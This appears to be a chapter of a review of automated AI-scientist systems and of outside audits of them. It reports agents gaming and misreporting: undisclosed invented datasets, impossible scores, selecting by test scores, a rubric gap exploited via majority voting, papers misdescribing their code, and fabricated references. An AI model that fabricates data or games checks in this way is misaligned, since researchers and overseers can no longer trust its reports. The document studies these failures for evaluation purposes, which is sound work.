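The trend is real, but it is unclear from the scores what improved, because the LLM reviewer reads only the finished PDF and newer models write both better prose and better code. One way to separate the two would be to have one strong model write up the experiments of all the others and check whether the trend remained.

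Sakana's next system provides some evidence on this point. In a test with 70 research projects, the company ranked them within each task by measured performance and by the LLM reviewer's score. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.44, so performance accounts for about a fifth of the variation in review rank (0.44² ≈ 0.19).

### The Agentic Scientist checks work against a rubric

Sakana released that system in October 2026. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the earlier machinery with general coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A controller runs several of these agents in parallel, passes each one the others' conclusions and checks their work.

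Before the search begins, each task needs a starting program, a program that scores candidates, and usually a third that tests the winner on separate data. People can write these programs, or agents can draft them from a short description. Their drafts work for simple tasks but may fail on larger ones. People prepared the tasks for the 70-project test by hand.

Every research cycle then has two agents. The ideation agent can read everything but may not run or change anything. It writes a falsifiable hypothesis, a plan, and a rubric, which is a list of requirements for the work. The execution agent tries to carry out the plan. Because the ideation agent writes the rubric before there are any results, the execution agent can't quietly redefine success afterwards.

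An attempt completes the contract if it satisfies every item in the rubric, but a separate rule determines which program the next cycle builds on. That program needs only to pass the evaluator's correctness check and beat the previous best score, so it can fail part of its rubric and still be used.

This version checks the writing stage more thoroughly than any other Sakana version does. Agents run ablations and further analyses on the winning program. The writer agent then produces the paper and a map that links each claim to the file that supports it. Ordinary code checks the links, and an independent audit agent looks for numbers or conclusions that contradict the data. The writer revises until the checks pass or the loop ends.

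A development version helped produce a paper on error diffusion, an old method for training neural networks without the usual backward pass. ALIFE 2026, an artificial-life conference, accepted the paper as a talk, with one strong accept, one weak accept and one weak reject. The work was a collaboration in which people chose the subject, wrote the first rubrics, moved the method to a new set of problems and checked the code, tables and references. Before submission, they inserted text equal to 17.5% of the draft's length and deleted 10.7%. Where the draft said that the new method "significantly exceeds" the standard one, they changed the wording to "on par". They also removed citations that didn't support the claims and added a missing citation to the original work on error diffusion.

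### What helped and what slipped through

The autonomous runs produced some substantial results. In one run, an agent had to improve a method that stores the contents of long documents in small add-ons to a language model, which kept confusing facts from different parts of a document. Using Claude Opus 5, the system found that the add-ons should depend on the question. This raised accuracy on a test of finding hidden numbers to 98.0%, compared with at most 51.7% for the other approaches it tried. The test is artificial, so the gain on real documents could be much smaller. In another run, an agent designed an optimiser that matched or beat a standard one on five of seven unseen robot-control tasks.

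Lange and colleagues used a third problem, training a small model to solve mathematics questions, to find out which parts of the system matter. Over 50 cycles, the best programs raised accuracy on held-out questions from 47.8% to as much as 68.0%, mostly by combining known techniques. They varied three things, with three runs of each set-up:

- **Number of workers.** Two parallel workers matched one worker's best score in less than half the time. Four did no better than two, perhaps because they crowded around the same improvements.
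- **Shared knowledge.** Workers that could read each other's conclusions progressed faster, but their best final score was not significantly higher than that of workers kept apart.
- **Model and coding program.** The open-source program Pi, running Kimi K3, roughly matched Claude Code with Opus 4.7 at a quarter of the cost. Codex followed its instructions too literally and never tuned its settings.

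The result on shared knowledge is relevant to AgentRxiv, whose experiment could not separate the benefit of sharing from that of memory. In Sakana's version, the isolated workers kept their own memories, and most of the benefit of sharing disappeared from the final scores. Three runs are too few to be conclusive, but this fits the suspicion that AgentRxiv's gain came mainly from having a memory at all.

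The most instructive failure was a gap in the rubric. In two of the three runs with Pi, the agent switched the program from one answer per test question to self-consistency, the vote among several answers. The task was to improve the training, but voting raises accuracy without doing that. No rubric item prohibited the switch, and the evaluator didn't flag it. Lange and colleagues found it only when they read the programs, and they excluded the affected results. The same switch had occurred in some of the runs without shared knowledge.

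A rubric covers only the tricks its author has thought of. This one is easy to add now, but the next system will have a different one.

### ScientistTwo puts a critic at almost every stage

Google's *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, September 2026) relies on many critics instead of one controller. In most stages, one agent produces something, a critic accepts it, rejects it or asks for improvements, and another agent makes the improvements. This repeats up to a fixed limit. Gemini 3.6 Flash plays most of the roles, while Claude Code with Opus 4.8 does the programming.

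Each problem starts from a recent paper with public code, and the agents try to beat the paper's method. They list the method's weaknesses, propose ideas, and test the most novel ones on a small part of the data. If an idea beats the baseline there, they test it on the full benchmark. The system then removes parts of the best method to see what caused the gain, writes a paper, and has a simulated reviewer criticise it. A rebuttal agent answers the criticisms by running new experiments as well as rewording the text.

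The critics can reject results that look like successes. On one medical problem, a new method beat the original on five of six measures. Based on the ablations, the critic attributed most of the gain to two general training tricks and did not accept the proposed mechanism as a contribution. Agent Laboratory's scorer has no comparable test.

No critic checks the reproduction of the original method on the small sample. A poor reproduction would make a new idea look better than it is. The later comparison with the published result guards against this if both experiments use the same conditions.

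### Beating 86 of 107 papers

ScientistTwo improved on 86 (80.4%) of 107 papers accepted at ICML, NeurIPS or ICLR in 2025 or 2026. The average gain among those 86 was 25.2%, but a few very large gains pull the average up, so the median of 7.7% gives a better idea of a typical result. Even the median is probably a little high, because the system, like AgentRxiv, selects its best method on the same full benchmark it uses to report the gain.

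Each of the NeurIPS problems took about two and a half days and cost $3,765 on average, about 1,600 times the price of an Agent Laboratory run with gpt-4o in early 2025. Most of the extra money pays for repeated experiments.

Nam and colleagues tested the papers with two LLM reviewers. ScholarPeer also works inside the system, where it supplies the criticisms that the agents respond to. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer had no part in the process. On the 49 successful ICML problems, the scores out of 10 developed as follows:

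| Rounds of simulated review | ScholarPeer, used by the system | Papers it accepts | Stanford reviewer, not used | Papers it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 | 46.9% | 5.6 | 49.0% |
| 1 | 6.9 | 79.6% | 5.8 | 73.5% |
| 2 | 7.6 | 93.9% | 5.7 | 69.4% |

Over two rounds, the inside reviewer's score rose by 2.4 points and the outside reviewer's by 0.1. Schmidgall and colleagues' results left open how much an LLM reviewer's high scores depend on the system revising papers to suit that reviewer. Here, such revision seems to account for most of the high scores. The revisions did help somewhat by the outside reviewer's standard, raising its acceptance rate by 20 percentage points. Many papers must have been close enough to its cut-off for a small improvement to get them accepted. The second round brought no further benefit.

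The Stanford reviewer would accept 72.1% of all 86 successes and gave them an average score of 5.7. It gave the human-written NeurIPS papers an average of 5.5 and the ICML papers, all conference spotlights, 6.1. Seven papers by AI-Researcher averaged 2.4, and three by the second AI Scientist averaged 2.5. Those ten papers came from older models, so the gap can't all be due to the design.

Nine experienced human reviewers also read 33 of the papers and compared them with the human originals, on a scale where 3 means equal quality. The overall average was 3.0. The reviewers preferred the AI papers' choice of baselines and benchmarks (3.5) and slightly preferred the humans' methods (2.9). This is strong evidence that the papers are good as papers, but the human authors came up with the original problems and methods, and ScientistTwo started from their code.

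### When the paper and the code disagree

Nam and colleagues also tested whether each paper reports what its code did. Their audit reruns the code, looks for rule-breaking, checks that the references exist, and compares the described method with the program. They ran it on the ICML papers with and without the agents that repair such faults.

Without the repair agents, every reported score could still pass the rerun, in contrast to the invented numbers in AgentRxiv. But 11 of 50 papers described a method that differed from the code, one program broke the rules of its task, and 19 of 1,840 references did not exist. With all the repair agents, the final 49 papers passed every check.

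The perfect final score warrants some caution because the repair agents look for the same faults that the audit counts. The figure of 11 in 50 is more useful. It suggests that, even with models from 2026 and results that hold up, about a fifth of papers may misdescribe their own method unless something compares the text with the code. Nine human readers with only the PDF would be unlikely to notice these errors.

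### What each stage receives and who checks it

| System | From idea to experiment | From experiment to paper | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Researcher | Formulas with matching code, and a plan | Code, logs, results and the agents' reasoning | Advisor agent reads the code; the writer applies a checklist to its own text |
| The AI Scientist, template-free | A structured idea with hypothesis, set-up and measures | A condensed journal, which a language model writes | Models judge code, plots and experiments; LLM reviewer reads the PDF |
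| The Agentic Scientist | Hypothesis, plan and rubric | Results, raw files and a summary for guidance | Scoring program, rubric, and an auditor with access to the data |
| ScientistTwo | Idea and a working copy of the original method | The idea, benchmark results and ablations | Critics at most stages; agents compare the paper with the code |

The hand-off to the writer differs most. In the template-free AI Scientist, one model summarizes the experiment journal before another writes the paper. If the summary omits a failed run, the writer may have no record of it. The Agentic Scientist also passes on a summary, but the writer may use it only for interpretation and must take every number from the results or the raw files. This rule takes little extra work and removes an obvious source of fabricated results.

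Agents pass on ideas more reliably than results. All four systems pass on a fairly explicit plan, and AI-Researcher's is the most detailed because it includes working code. Yet AI-Researcher's programs averaged only 2.65 out of 5 for correctness. A detailed plan didn't make up for the limits of the models using it, at least in 2025.

Most checks still consist of one language model judging another's work. *Autonomous Research Agents*, an August 2026 survey, found no language-model system whose internal check had been validated by outside evidence. It concludes that these AI scientists automate the production of papers but do not yet provide independent verification. ScientistTwo and The Agentic Scientist, which appeared shortly afterwards, partly address this by rerunning code and scoring the winner on separate data. Neither method replaces a person who knows what the experiment was for. For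 example, the code behind Pi's majority vote ran correctly and would have produced the same inflated accuracy on every rerun.

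## Outside tests of Agent Laboratory and rival systems

Most evidence about simulated labs comes from their developers. Two outside groups have run Agent Laboratory alongside its rivals, one to look for bad scientific method and the other to see how reviewers judge the papers these systems produce.

The search for bad method came from Carnegie Mellon University in September 2025. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested Agent Laboratory and the template-free version of The AI Scientist (v2) for four faults that human researchers also commit:

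- choosing benchmarks (standard test datasets) that make a method look good
- data leakage, where information from the test data gets into the training or tuning of a model
- misuse of metrics, such as reporting only the most flattering measure of success
- selection after the fact, where researchers try many methods on the test data and report only the winner

Both systems ran on their default models, except that The AI Scientist wrote its code with o3-mini because Anthropic had deprecated Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

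### A puzzle with a known answer

Public datasets are unsuitable for such an audit because a language model may have memorised them in training. Luo and colleagues therefore invented a task called Symbolic Pattern Reasoning. Each example is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule decides whether the correct label is "accept" or "reject". It might, for instance, accept only rows with exactly three triangles, a red symbol in fourth place and an even number of squares. The lab receives labelled examples and has to build a program that predicts the labels of new ones.

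Because Luo and colleagues wrote the rules, they knew which datasets were hard and how well a perfect program could do.

### Choosing the benchmarks

In the benchmark test, each system had to pick four of 20 datasets. Luo and colleagues gave the datasets random five-letter names to hide their difficulty, and shuffled the list for every run. However, they showed the systems the best known accuracy on each dataset, which was higher for the easy ones.

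Agent Laboratory chose datasets in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four on the list. A random choice would produce that set about once in 4,845 runs. When Luo and colleagues removed the accuracy figures, the share barely changed, at 79.6%. So Agent Laboratory was mostly following the order of the list rather than cherry-picking datasets by accuracy. In a real project, the datasets in its paper could depend on the order in which a user typed them.

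The AI Scientist did respond to the accuracy figures. It chose about evenly from the five difficulty levels when it didn't have the figures, but 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest level when it did.

Luo and colleagues rightly call this a bias towards easy datasets, but the instructions partly encouraged it by requiring the system to justify its choice by how the datasets "align with your algorithm's strengths". An easy dataset also has a higher score to beat, so choosing one raises the accuracy reported in the paper but leaves less room for improvement. Only 350 of the 1,000 research ideas named any datasets.

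### A score that should be impossible

Leakage is hard to prove from a high score, because the method might just be good. Luo and colleagues therefore made a dataset with a known limit on the score a system could expect without leakage. They randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels without telling the systems.

Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 test labels are wrong, and a program has worked out the hidden rule perfectly. It agrees with the 8,000 correct labels and disagrees with the 2,000 wrong ones, so it scores 80%. More generally, if a program finds the true answer with probability $a$ and a random share $\eta$ of the labels is wrong, its expected accuracy is

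$$A = a(1-\eta) + (1-a)\eta$$

The second term covers cases in which the program makes a mistake and the label is also wrong. As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, $A$ is highest when $a = 1$, where it equals $1-\eta$. A program can score well above that limit only if it has learned which labels are wrong, for example by training on the test labels, or if it isn't using the supplied test data.

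Small excesses are weak evidence. If each label has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, luck alone typically moves the score on 10,000 examples by about 0.4 points.

Each system did 20 runs, half with 20% noise and half with 30%.

| | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with test accuracy above the limit | 1 | 5 |
| Largest excess over the limit | 1 point | 30 points |
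| Runs with test accuracy below 60% | 9 | 0 |
| Runs in which the auditors found a cut-down or invented dataset | 2 | 5 |

Luo and colleagues found no case in which either system trained on the test data. The AI Scientist reported impossible scores of 100% three times and 97.5% once because it had changed which data it used. In all five of its suspect runs, it had used only part of the supplied data or made up a new dataset, and some of the papers didn't mention the change. A dataset generated from a clean rule contains no flipped labels, so a program can score 100% on it.

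Agent Laboratory scored above the 70% limit only once, with 71% in a run that used a subset of the data. On a subset of 1,000 examples, chance alone would typically shift the score by 1.4 points, so this result doesn't prove that the system can exceed the limit.

Agent Laboratory's other bad run is more worrying because the score alone couldn't have revealed the problem. The system invented a dataset and reported 66% accuracy, which is below the limit of 70%. Luo and colleagues found this by inspecting the run, and the reason recorded in the logs was faster training or prototyping. Neither of the two papers disclosed what had happened. Agent Laboratory makes its engineer agents load a real dataset during data preparation, but that evidently doesn't stop a later experiment from using a different one.

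The table also shows that nine of Agent Laboratory's 20 programs scored below 60%, on balanced data where random guessing would score about 50%. Luo and colleagues don't discuss this problem.

### Why agents invent data

Luo and colleagues suspect that the systems' internal scoring favours quick solutions that perform well. That may be right, but their task also added pressure. They presented the limit as the best existing result and told each system to "demonstrate improvements" on it, which no honest method could do. They also required each system to report test accuracy while saying that the test labels were withheld, so an agent that took this literally could not compute the number.

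Yang, Liu and Xu (2026), in *SciIntegrity-Bench*, tested the effect of pressure to complete a task. They wrote 33 scenarios in which the only correct response is to admit that the task can't be done, and ran them on seven recent language models. In the scenarios with missing data, all seven models generated synthetic data, differing only in whether they disclosed it. When the researchers removed the explicit demand to complete the task, undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%, but the models still made up data just as often.

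This suggests that developers can get much more honest reports by changing the prompt, although the habit of filling gaps will need a different fix. Agent Laboratory's prompts do the opposite by telling an agent that is running low on steps to finish and submit as soon as possible.

Inventing data is the most extreme unreported change that agents make when an experiment is difficult to run. *Beyond Execution* (2026) lists others, including training for fewer steps, lowering the resolution and using random weights in place of trained ones. The code still runs after these changes, as it does after the repairs in AgentRxiv.

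### Which measure gets into the paper

To test for misuse of metrics, Luo and colleagues needed two measures that were equally sensible but could disagree. They invented both. Shape-weighted accuracy gives more weight to rows with many different shapes:

$$\text{SWA} = \frac{\sum_i C_s(S_i)\,\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]}{\sum_i C_s(S_i)}$$

Here $C_s(S_i)$ is the number of different shapes in row $S_i$, and $\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$ is 1 if the program's label matches the given one and 0 otherwise. A row with four different shapes therefore counts four times as much as a row with one. Colour-weighted accuracy counts different colours instead.

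Luo and colleagues then flipped 30% of the test labels among rows with all four shapes, which lowers the shape measure more. A simple baseline program scored 68.0% on the shape measure and 71.5% on the colour measure. In another version, they flipped labels among rows with all four colours, and the same program scored 66.6% on the shape measure and 61.6% on the colour measure. A system that reports whichever score is higher would choose the colour measure in the first version and the shape measure in the second.

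Agent Laboratory mostly followed the order of the instructions. When the shape measure was listed first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which the colour measure would have looked better. According to the logs, it made this decision during planning, before it had any results. When the colour measure was listed first, it reported both measures in 17 of 20 runs. The other three runs reported only the shape measure, all in the version where that measure was higher. This is consistent with self-serving selection, but three runs are too few to establish it.

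The AI Scientist reported both measures in 22 of its 40 runs and only the shape measure in two. In the other 16 it reported neither, using alternatives such as training loss or a measure of its own. The instructions specified metrics "like" these two, so they didn't strictly forbid substitutes, but training loss is a poor one because it shows how well a model fits examples it has already seen.

### Picking winners by their test scores

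The selection test produced the clearest evidence of bad method. Machine-learning researchers normally choose between versions with a separate validation set, so that they can use the test set only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues tested whether the systems choose experiments by their test scores.

They took five experiments from each of 20 projects per system, ranked so that the best one had the highest training, validation and test accuracy. Then they copied each set and reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best validation score had the worst test score. They asked each system's own scorer to choose from both versions, ten times per project.

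| Experiment's rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

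The reversal affected both scorers, which shows that they used test results. The AI Scientist's scorer picked the worst experiment almost half the time. The two systems may differ because The AI Scientist compares all five experiments at once, so a high test score stands out, while Agent Laboratory scores each experiment separately.

The reversed sets are artificial. An experiment that does poorly in validation but very well on the test data probably has a bug, and a good researcher would investigate before choosing anything. In normal projects, the two scores rise and fall together, so choosing by test score does less damage. As with AgentRxiv's 40 methods, the damage grows with the number of versions tried and shrinks with the size of the test set. If six programs all had a true accuracy of about 70%, the best score among them would be about 2.5 points too high on AgentRxiv's 500 questions,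 but only about half a point too high on 10,000. Agent Laboratory's short searches limit the damage, while The AI Scientist's larger tree of experiments makes a lucky score more likely.

The repair is simple, at least on paper. Developers can withhold the test scores from the scorer until it has made its choice.

### Catching the faults with logs and code

These faults may not be visible in the finished paper. Luo and colleagues compared how well an LLM auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, detected them from the paper alone and from the paper with its logs and code. For each fault, they gave the auditor 200 projects, half of which had the fault, and it answered yes or no to whether each project had it.

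| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Faulty projects caught, with logs and code | Sound projects wrongly flagged, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

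With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as random guessing. The comparison is convincing because the auditor and the questions stayed the same and only the evidence changed.

An accuracy of 74% is still too low for a conference to rely on. If 100 papers out of 1,000 had a given fault, the auditor would catch 78 of them but also flag 270 sound papers, so fewer than a quarter of the flagged papers would have the fault. Real faults might also be harder to find than those in the experiment. Leakage and misuse of metrics were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so Luo and colleagues inserted examples by hand. These deliberate changes to the code may be more obvious than accidental ones.

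Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require logs and code with every AI-generated paper. According to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026), Shah is fairly optimistic about AI-led discovery but worries about a flood of poor papers. The proposed rule would do little against people who submit such papers under their own names, since they could leave out the logs.

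### The same gap with newer agents

The audit used models that are now old. In a more recent study at Cornell University, *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had three general coding agents write 117 papers on 13 areas of computer science. The agents received brief guidelines and were not divided into professors and students. Two of the researchers then compared each paper with its code and results files.

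| Agent and model | Papers whose numbers didn't match the files | Papers with fabricated references |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 5% | 8% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 31% | 36% |
| Kimi Code, K2.5 | 77% | 72% |

Each agent wrote 39 papers, and numbers failed to match in about 2, 12 or 30 of them, depending on the agent. Stronger models have not removed the problem, but the choice of agent matters a great deal. Codex reported its results most faithfully, but many of its papers were small pilot studies that couldn't answer their questions.

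Review scores again depended on what the reviewer could see. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which reads only the paper, gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, slightly above the weighted average for human submissions to ICLR 2025. When the three agents reviewed the papers with access to the code and logs, Claude Code's average fell by 0.85 points, Kimi Code's by 0.86 and Codex's by 0.42. The change of reviewers could explain part of this drop, so it is weaker evidence than Luo and colleagues' comparison. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top venue.

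They also tested the Stanford reviewer on 200 human papers from ICLR 2025. It favoured accepting 76% of the papers the conference had accepted, but also 52% of those it had rejected. This makes the same reviewer's approval of 72.1% of ScientistTwo's successes less impressive.

Other researchers have found similar mismatches. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a study, *Into the Unknown*, in which most of the 114 integrity failures were claims about work that was never done or numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence.

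### Eight prize papers and six systems

In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) tested more systems than Luo and colleagues did, but judged only the papers the systems produced. The Hannover team took eight award-winning papers from ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They turned each paper into a specification with its hypotheses, experimental design, measures and key findings, and adapted the specification for six systems.

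The systems included Agent Laboratory, AI-Researcher and the two versions of The AI Scientist. Tiny Scientist is another pipeline that runs experiments and writes papers. CycleResearcher is a language model trained to write papers from a topic and a bibliography, and it runs no experiments.

Running each of six systems on eight specifications should have produced 48 papers, but three runs failed and eight papers were shorter than the three-page minimum. Three LLM reviewers from the platform of ICAIS 2025, a conference on AI scientists, judged the remaining 37 and accepted ten. Human researchers then reviewed those ten.

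| System | Models | Accepted by LLM reviewers | Human reviews that flagged fabricated or unsupported claims | Typical cost per paper | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | o3-mini | 5 | 59% | $0.92 | 18 minutes |
| AI-Researcher | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | 1 | 100% | $17.72 | 38 minutes |
| CycleResearcher | Its own 12-billion-parameter model | 4 together with Tiny Scientist | 33% | $0.46 | 4 minutes |
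| Tiny Scientist | GPT-4o | 4 together with CycleResearcher | 67% | $1.09 | 46 minutes |
| The AI Scientist, first version | GPT-4o | 0 | None reviewed | About $15 | 8 hours |
| The AI Scientist v2 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini | 0 | None reviewed | Not given | Not given |

Agent Laboratory did best, but it also had the most help. GPT-5 read each prize paper and wrote notes for Agent Laboratory on planning, data, experiments, interpretation and writing. Tiny Scientist received a short statement of the research goal and question, while AI-Researcher received the paper's title and a list of earlier papers with their abstracts. Gaddipati and colleagues say that all the systems received the same content, but this is hard to reconcile with their own finding that systems with richer input wrote papers closer to the originals. Rich input wasn't enough by itself, since The AI Scientist v2 received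 the original abstract and none of its papers were accepted.

The sample settings for Agent Laboratory also switch on co-pilot mode, so its runs may not have been fully autonomous.

Two of the eight prize papers are position papers, one on peer review and one on AI safety and the future of work. They argue for a view, so it isn't obvious what replicating them would mean.

### What human reviewers made of the ten papers

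The human reviewers had research experience in machine learning and knew that AI systems had written the papers. They rated the papers on a six-point scale from strong reject to strong accept, and every system's average fell between borderline reject and reject. Agent Laboratory averaged 3.2. It received one strong accept, and its scores varied widely. All the reviewers of AI-Researcher's single paper gave it a strong reject. The paper's experimental section still had placeholders instead of the names of the dataset and measures.

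Reviewers often criticised Agent Laboratory for testing its methods only on synthetic data. The system also invented a dataset in the audit, but it did not disclose this there, whereas the reviewers could see that the data were synthetic.

Across all the systems, reviewers flagged fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their evaluations. CycleResearcher had the lowest rate, 33%, but it can't run code, so any experimental result it reports as its own is fabricated. If its accepted papers contained such results, reviewers missed the fabrication about two times in three, even though they knew a machine had written the text. The low rate probably reflects fluent writing. Agent Laboratory's 59% likewise doesn't measure how many of its results were false, partly because the flag also covers claims that merely lack support, which are much more common than invented results in human papers.

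Some failures in Tiny Scientist's logs arose between agent roles. Its Thinker agent once planned to use an image-processing network on a dataset of written Yelp reviews. In another case, its Coder agent built a model that expected text, images and sound, although the data contained only text. The Coder then spent its attempts trying to repair the code when the fault was in the plan. AgentRxiv's laboratories had the same problem when their engineer agents couldn't send back an impossible plan. Gaddipati and colleagues recommend checks in both directions, so that a failed experiment can change the plan.

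### How well do human and automated scores agree?

For the ten papers that people reviewed, the correlation between human and automated overall ratings was 0.29, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Gaddipati and colleagues conclude that automated reviews don't reliably capture human judgement, as Schmidgall and colleagues had already concluded about their own papers.

Ten papers are too few to measure the correlation well. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.42 to 0.78, so the true correlation could be anywhere from moderately negative to strongly positive. All ten papers had also passed the automated review, and leaving out low scorers tends to weaken a correlation. People never saw the 27 papers that the LLM reviewers rejected, so it is unknown whether any of them were good.

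The ratings agreed much better on soundness (0.77) and on the significance of the contribution (0.84). Perhaps the LLM reviewers detect weak experiments but give them too little weight in the overall score. That would be easier to fix than failing to detect them at all, although these figures come from the same ten papers.

### Does spending more help?

Gaddipati and colleagues conclude that the design of a system matters more than the amount of computing. Their main example is that the cheapest system, CycleResearcher, beat the most expensive, AI-Researcher, in human evaluation. The abstract puts the difference in input tokens at 38-fold. In fact, 38 is roughly the ratio of the costs:

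$$\frac{\$17.72}{\$0.46} \approx 38.5$$

The difference in tokens is about 840-fold, with 6.8 million for AI-Researcher and 8,100 for CycleResearcher.

The comparison is weaker than either number implies, because the human evaluation included only one paper from AI-Researcher and at most three from CycleResearcher. CycleResearcher is also cheap because it skips the experiments. A benchmark that judges only the text gives no credit for running experiments, so it makes inventing results look like good value.

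Comparing Agent Laboratory with AI-Researcher is more useful, since both run experiments. Agent Laboratory used about an eleventh of the tokens and received five acceptances to AI-Researcher's one. The two systems had different models and notes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their designs. It does show that a large token budget can't make up for missing results in a paper.

The benchmark has other limits:

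- The models were all more than a year old by May 2026.
- Agent Laboratory had only two steps to improve its experiment and two to improve its report.
- Each system wrote at most eight papers, and nobody checked the code behind any of them.
- The paper gives the automated ratings as out of 4 in the text and out of 6 in a figure. One paper scored 4.5, so the text must be wrong.
- With three reviews for each of ten papers, the overall share of flagged reviews would have to be 57% or 60%, so the figure of 59% doesn't fit the stated number of reviews.

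These limits make the ranking of systems unreliable. They cast less doubt on the main result, which is that most of the papers that passed the automated screening still failed human evaluation.

### Does a finished paper establish a finding?

*Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) offers a general account of why this happens. A system achieves "workflow closure" when it goes from idea to evaluated paper without human help. The stricter standard of "scientific closure" requires the work to hold up against several goals that can't be reduced to one number, pass checks by something independent of its producer, and reach researchers who can dispute it and build on it.

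Wang and colleagues at Yale argue that developers who want a loop to run cheaply and without interruption will replace the several goals with a single score, independent checking with self-review, and acceptance by a field with a finished paper. These internal substitutes support one another, because a single score is easy to check internally, and once the internal check seems sufficient, there is little reason to show the work to anyone else.

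Researchers used public papers and code to rate how far 21 systems showed three problems. Seventeen let a single score govern progress, 15 relied on internal checking, and 19 ended in a score or paper with no standing route to outside criticism. No system fully solved any of these problems. Agent Laboratory received the worst rating on all three because it works towards completed stages and paper-quality scores, has related agents review one another, and shares papers only with other agents through AgentRxiv.

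To the objection that outside checks are too slow to scale, Wang and colleagues answer that most steps can use internal scores, as long as claims are treated as established only on outside evidence. Another objection is that human science also relies on imperfect review. They agree, but point out that human researchers work in separate laboratories with different methods and incentives, which slows the spread of a shared mistake. An automated loop can repeat the same mistake in every stage within an hour.

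The basic distinction is sound, and the outside tests illustrate it. The Agent Laboratory run that invented its data completed every step and produced an ordinary-looking accuracy. *VERITAS* (2026) reports that, in work on medical images, single-model systems running on GPT-5.2 gave the right yes-or-no answer up to 92% of the time on the five hardest hypotheses, but their statistical evidence was never correct. So even a finished analysis with a true conclusion may lack valid evidence for it.

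The audit's selection test also supports the claim about single scores. Both systems' scorers favored experiments with good test results, although validation results should have determined the choice.

Independent checking seems to be of little use without access to the evidence. In the audit, Gemini judged work by systems it had no part in, and it did no better than chance when it saw only the paper. It became useful only when it saw the logs and code. CycleResearcher's human reviewers were even more independent, and they usually didn't flag fabrication. Wang and colleagues propose recording what each checker inspected, but their coding of the 21 systems concentrates on who does the checking.

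That coding has two weaknesses. They treat CRISPR-GPT, which designs gene-editing experiments, as a positive example because an expert must approve key steps. Agent Laboratory's co-pilot mode lets a person reject the work at every stage, but their stated reasons for how they coded it don't mention this. The difference may be that co-pilot mode is optional, but then the same software should be coded differently depending on how people use it. They also class Kaggle scores as an internal check for AIDE, but accept public leaderboard scores as an external check for ERA, a Google system that writes scientific software.

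The codes also don't predict quality, and Wang and colleagues don't claim they do. AI-Researcher was the only system to get the milder code on all three problems, partly because it has a public product with outside users. But its one accepted paper in MLReplicate was the one that every human reviewer rejected most strongly.

Their most practical proposal is that a system should deliver a package of separate claims, each with its evidence, code, data sources and known failures. Readers could then check which dataset each accuracy figure came from, and Agent Laboratory's invented dataset would have been easy to spot.

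## Research attempts that experts followed and judged

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) follows four machine-learning projects from the first idea onwards and records where each one went wrong, which a finished paper rarely shows. Trehan and Chopra, of the research group Lossfunk, wanted to know how far language models could get with simple tools and little guidance. Three of the projects failed, and a conference for AI-written research accepted the paper from the fourth.

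### Six agents and a shared folder

Lossfunk's system has one agent for each stage, and none of them plays a professor or a student. All six ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025:

- The idea agent combines two published papers into a new research idea.
- The hypotheses agent turns the idea into testable claims, with datasets, baselines and measures.
- The planning agent writes step-by-step instructions for the programming.
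- The evaluation agent checks whether an experiment really tested the hypothesis and whether the statistics hold up.
- The revision agent decides what to change after a failure.
- The outlining agent plans the paper.

Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote and ran the programs and turned the outline into a full paper.

Lossfunk's agents hand off work through a shared folder that holds the idea, hypotheses, plan, code and results. Each agent gets a list of the files and chooses which to open, whereas in Agent Laboratory the program selects what each agent sees. Lossfunk's agents may therefore not open a file they need. The writing agent skipped the early notes on the idea and produced a draft that read like a list of experiments.

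People decided which ideas to pursue. The system drew on more than 135 papers from leading conferences, and four reviewer prompts helped narrow down the ideas. For three of the four finalists, Trehan and Chopra also asked the researchers who wrote the source papers for their opinion.

### Three failures

One project tried to teach agents to communicate with unfamiliar partners in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. At this stage the programmer's set-up still copied AIDE, the program from the early Kaggle tests, as well as Claude Code, and it required the whole experiment to fit in a single file. The model wrote a sketch and noted in the code that it was "not expected to reach impressive Hanabi scores". It also kept installing an abandoned version of the game software. When it had to use a replacement and something unrelated failed, it attributed the failure to the replacement and switched back.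 Trehan and Chopra gave up on the project after two runs.

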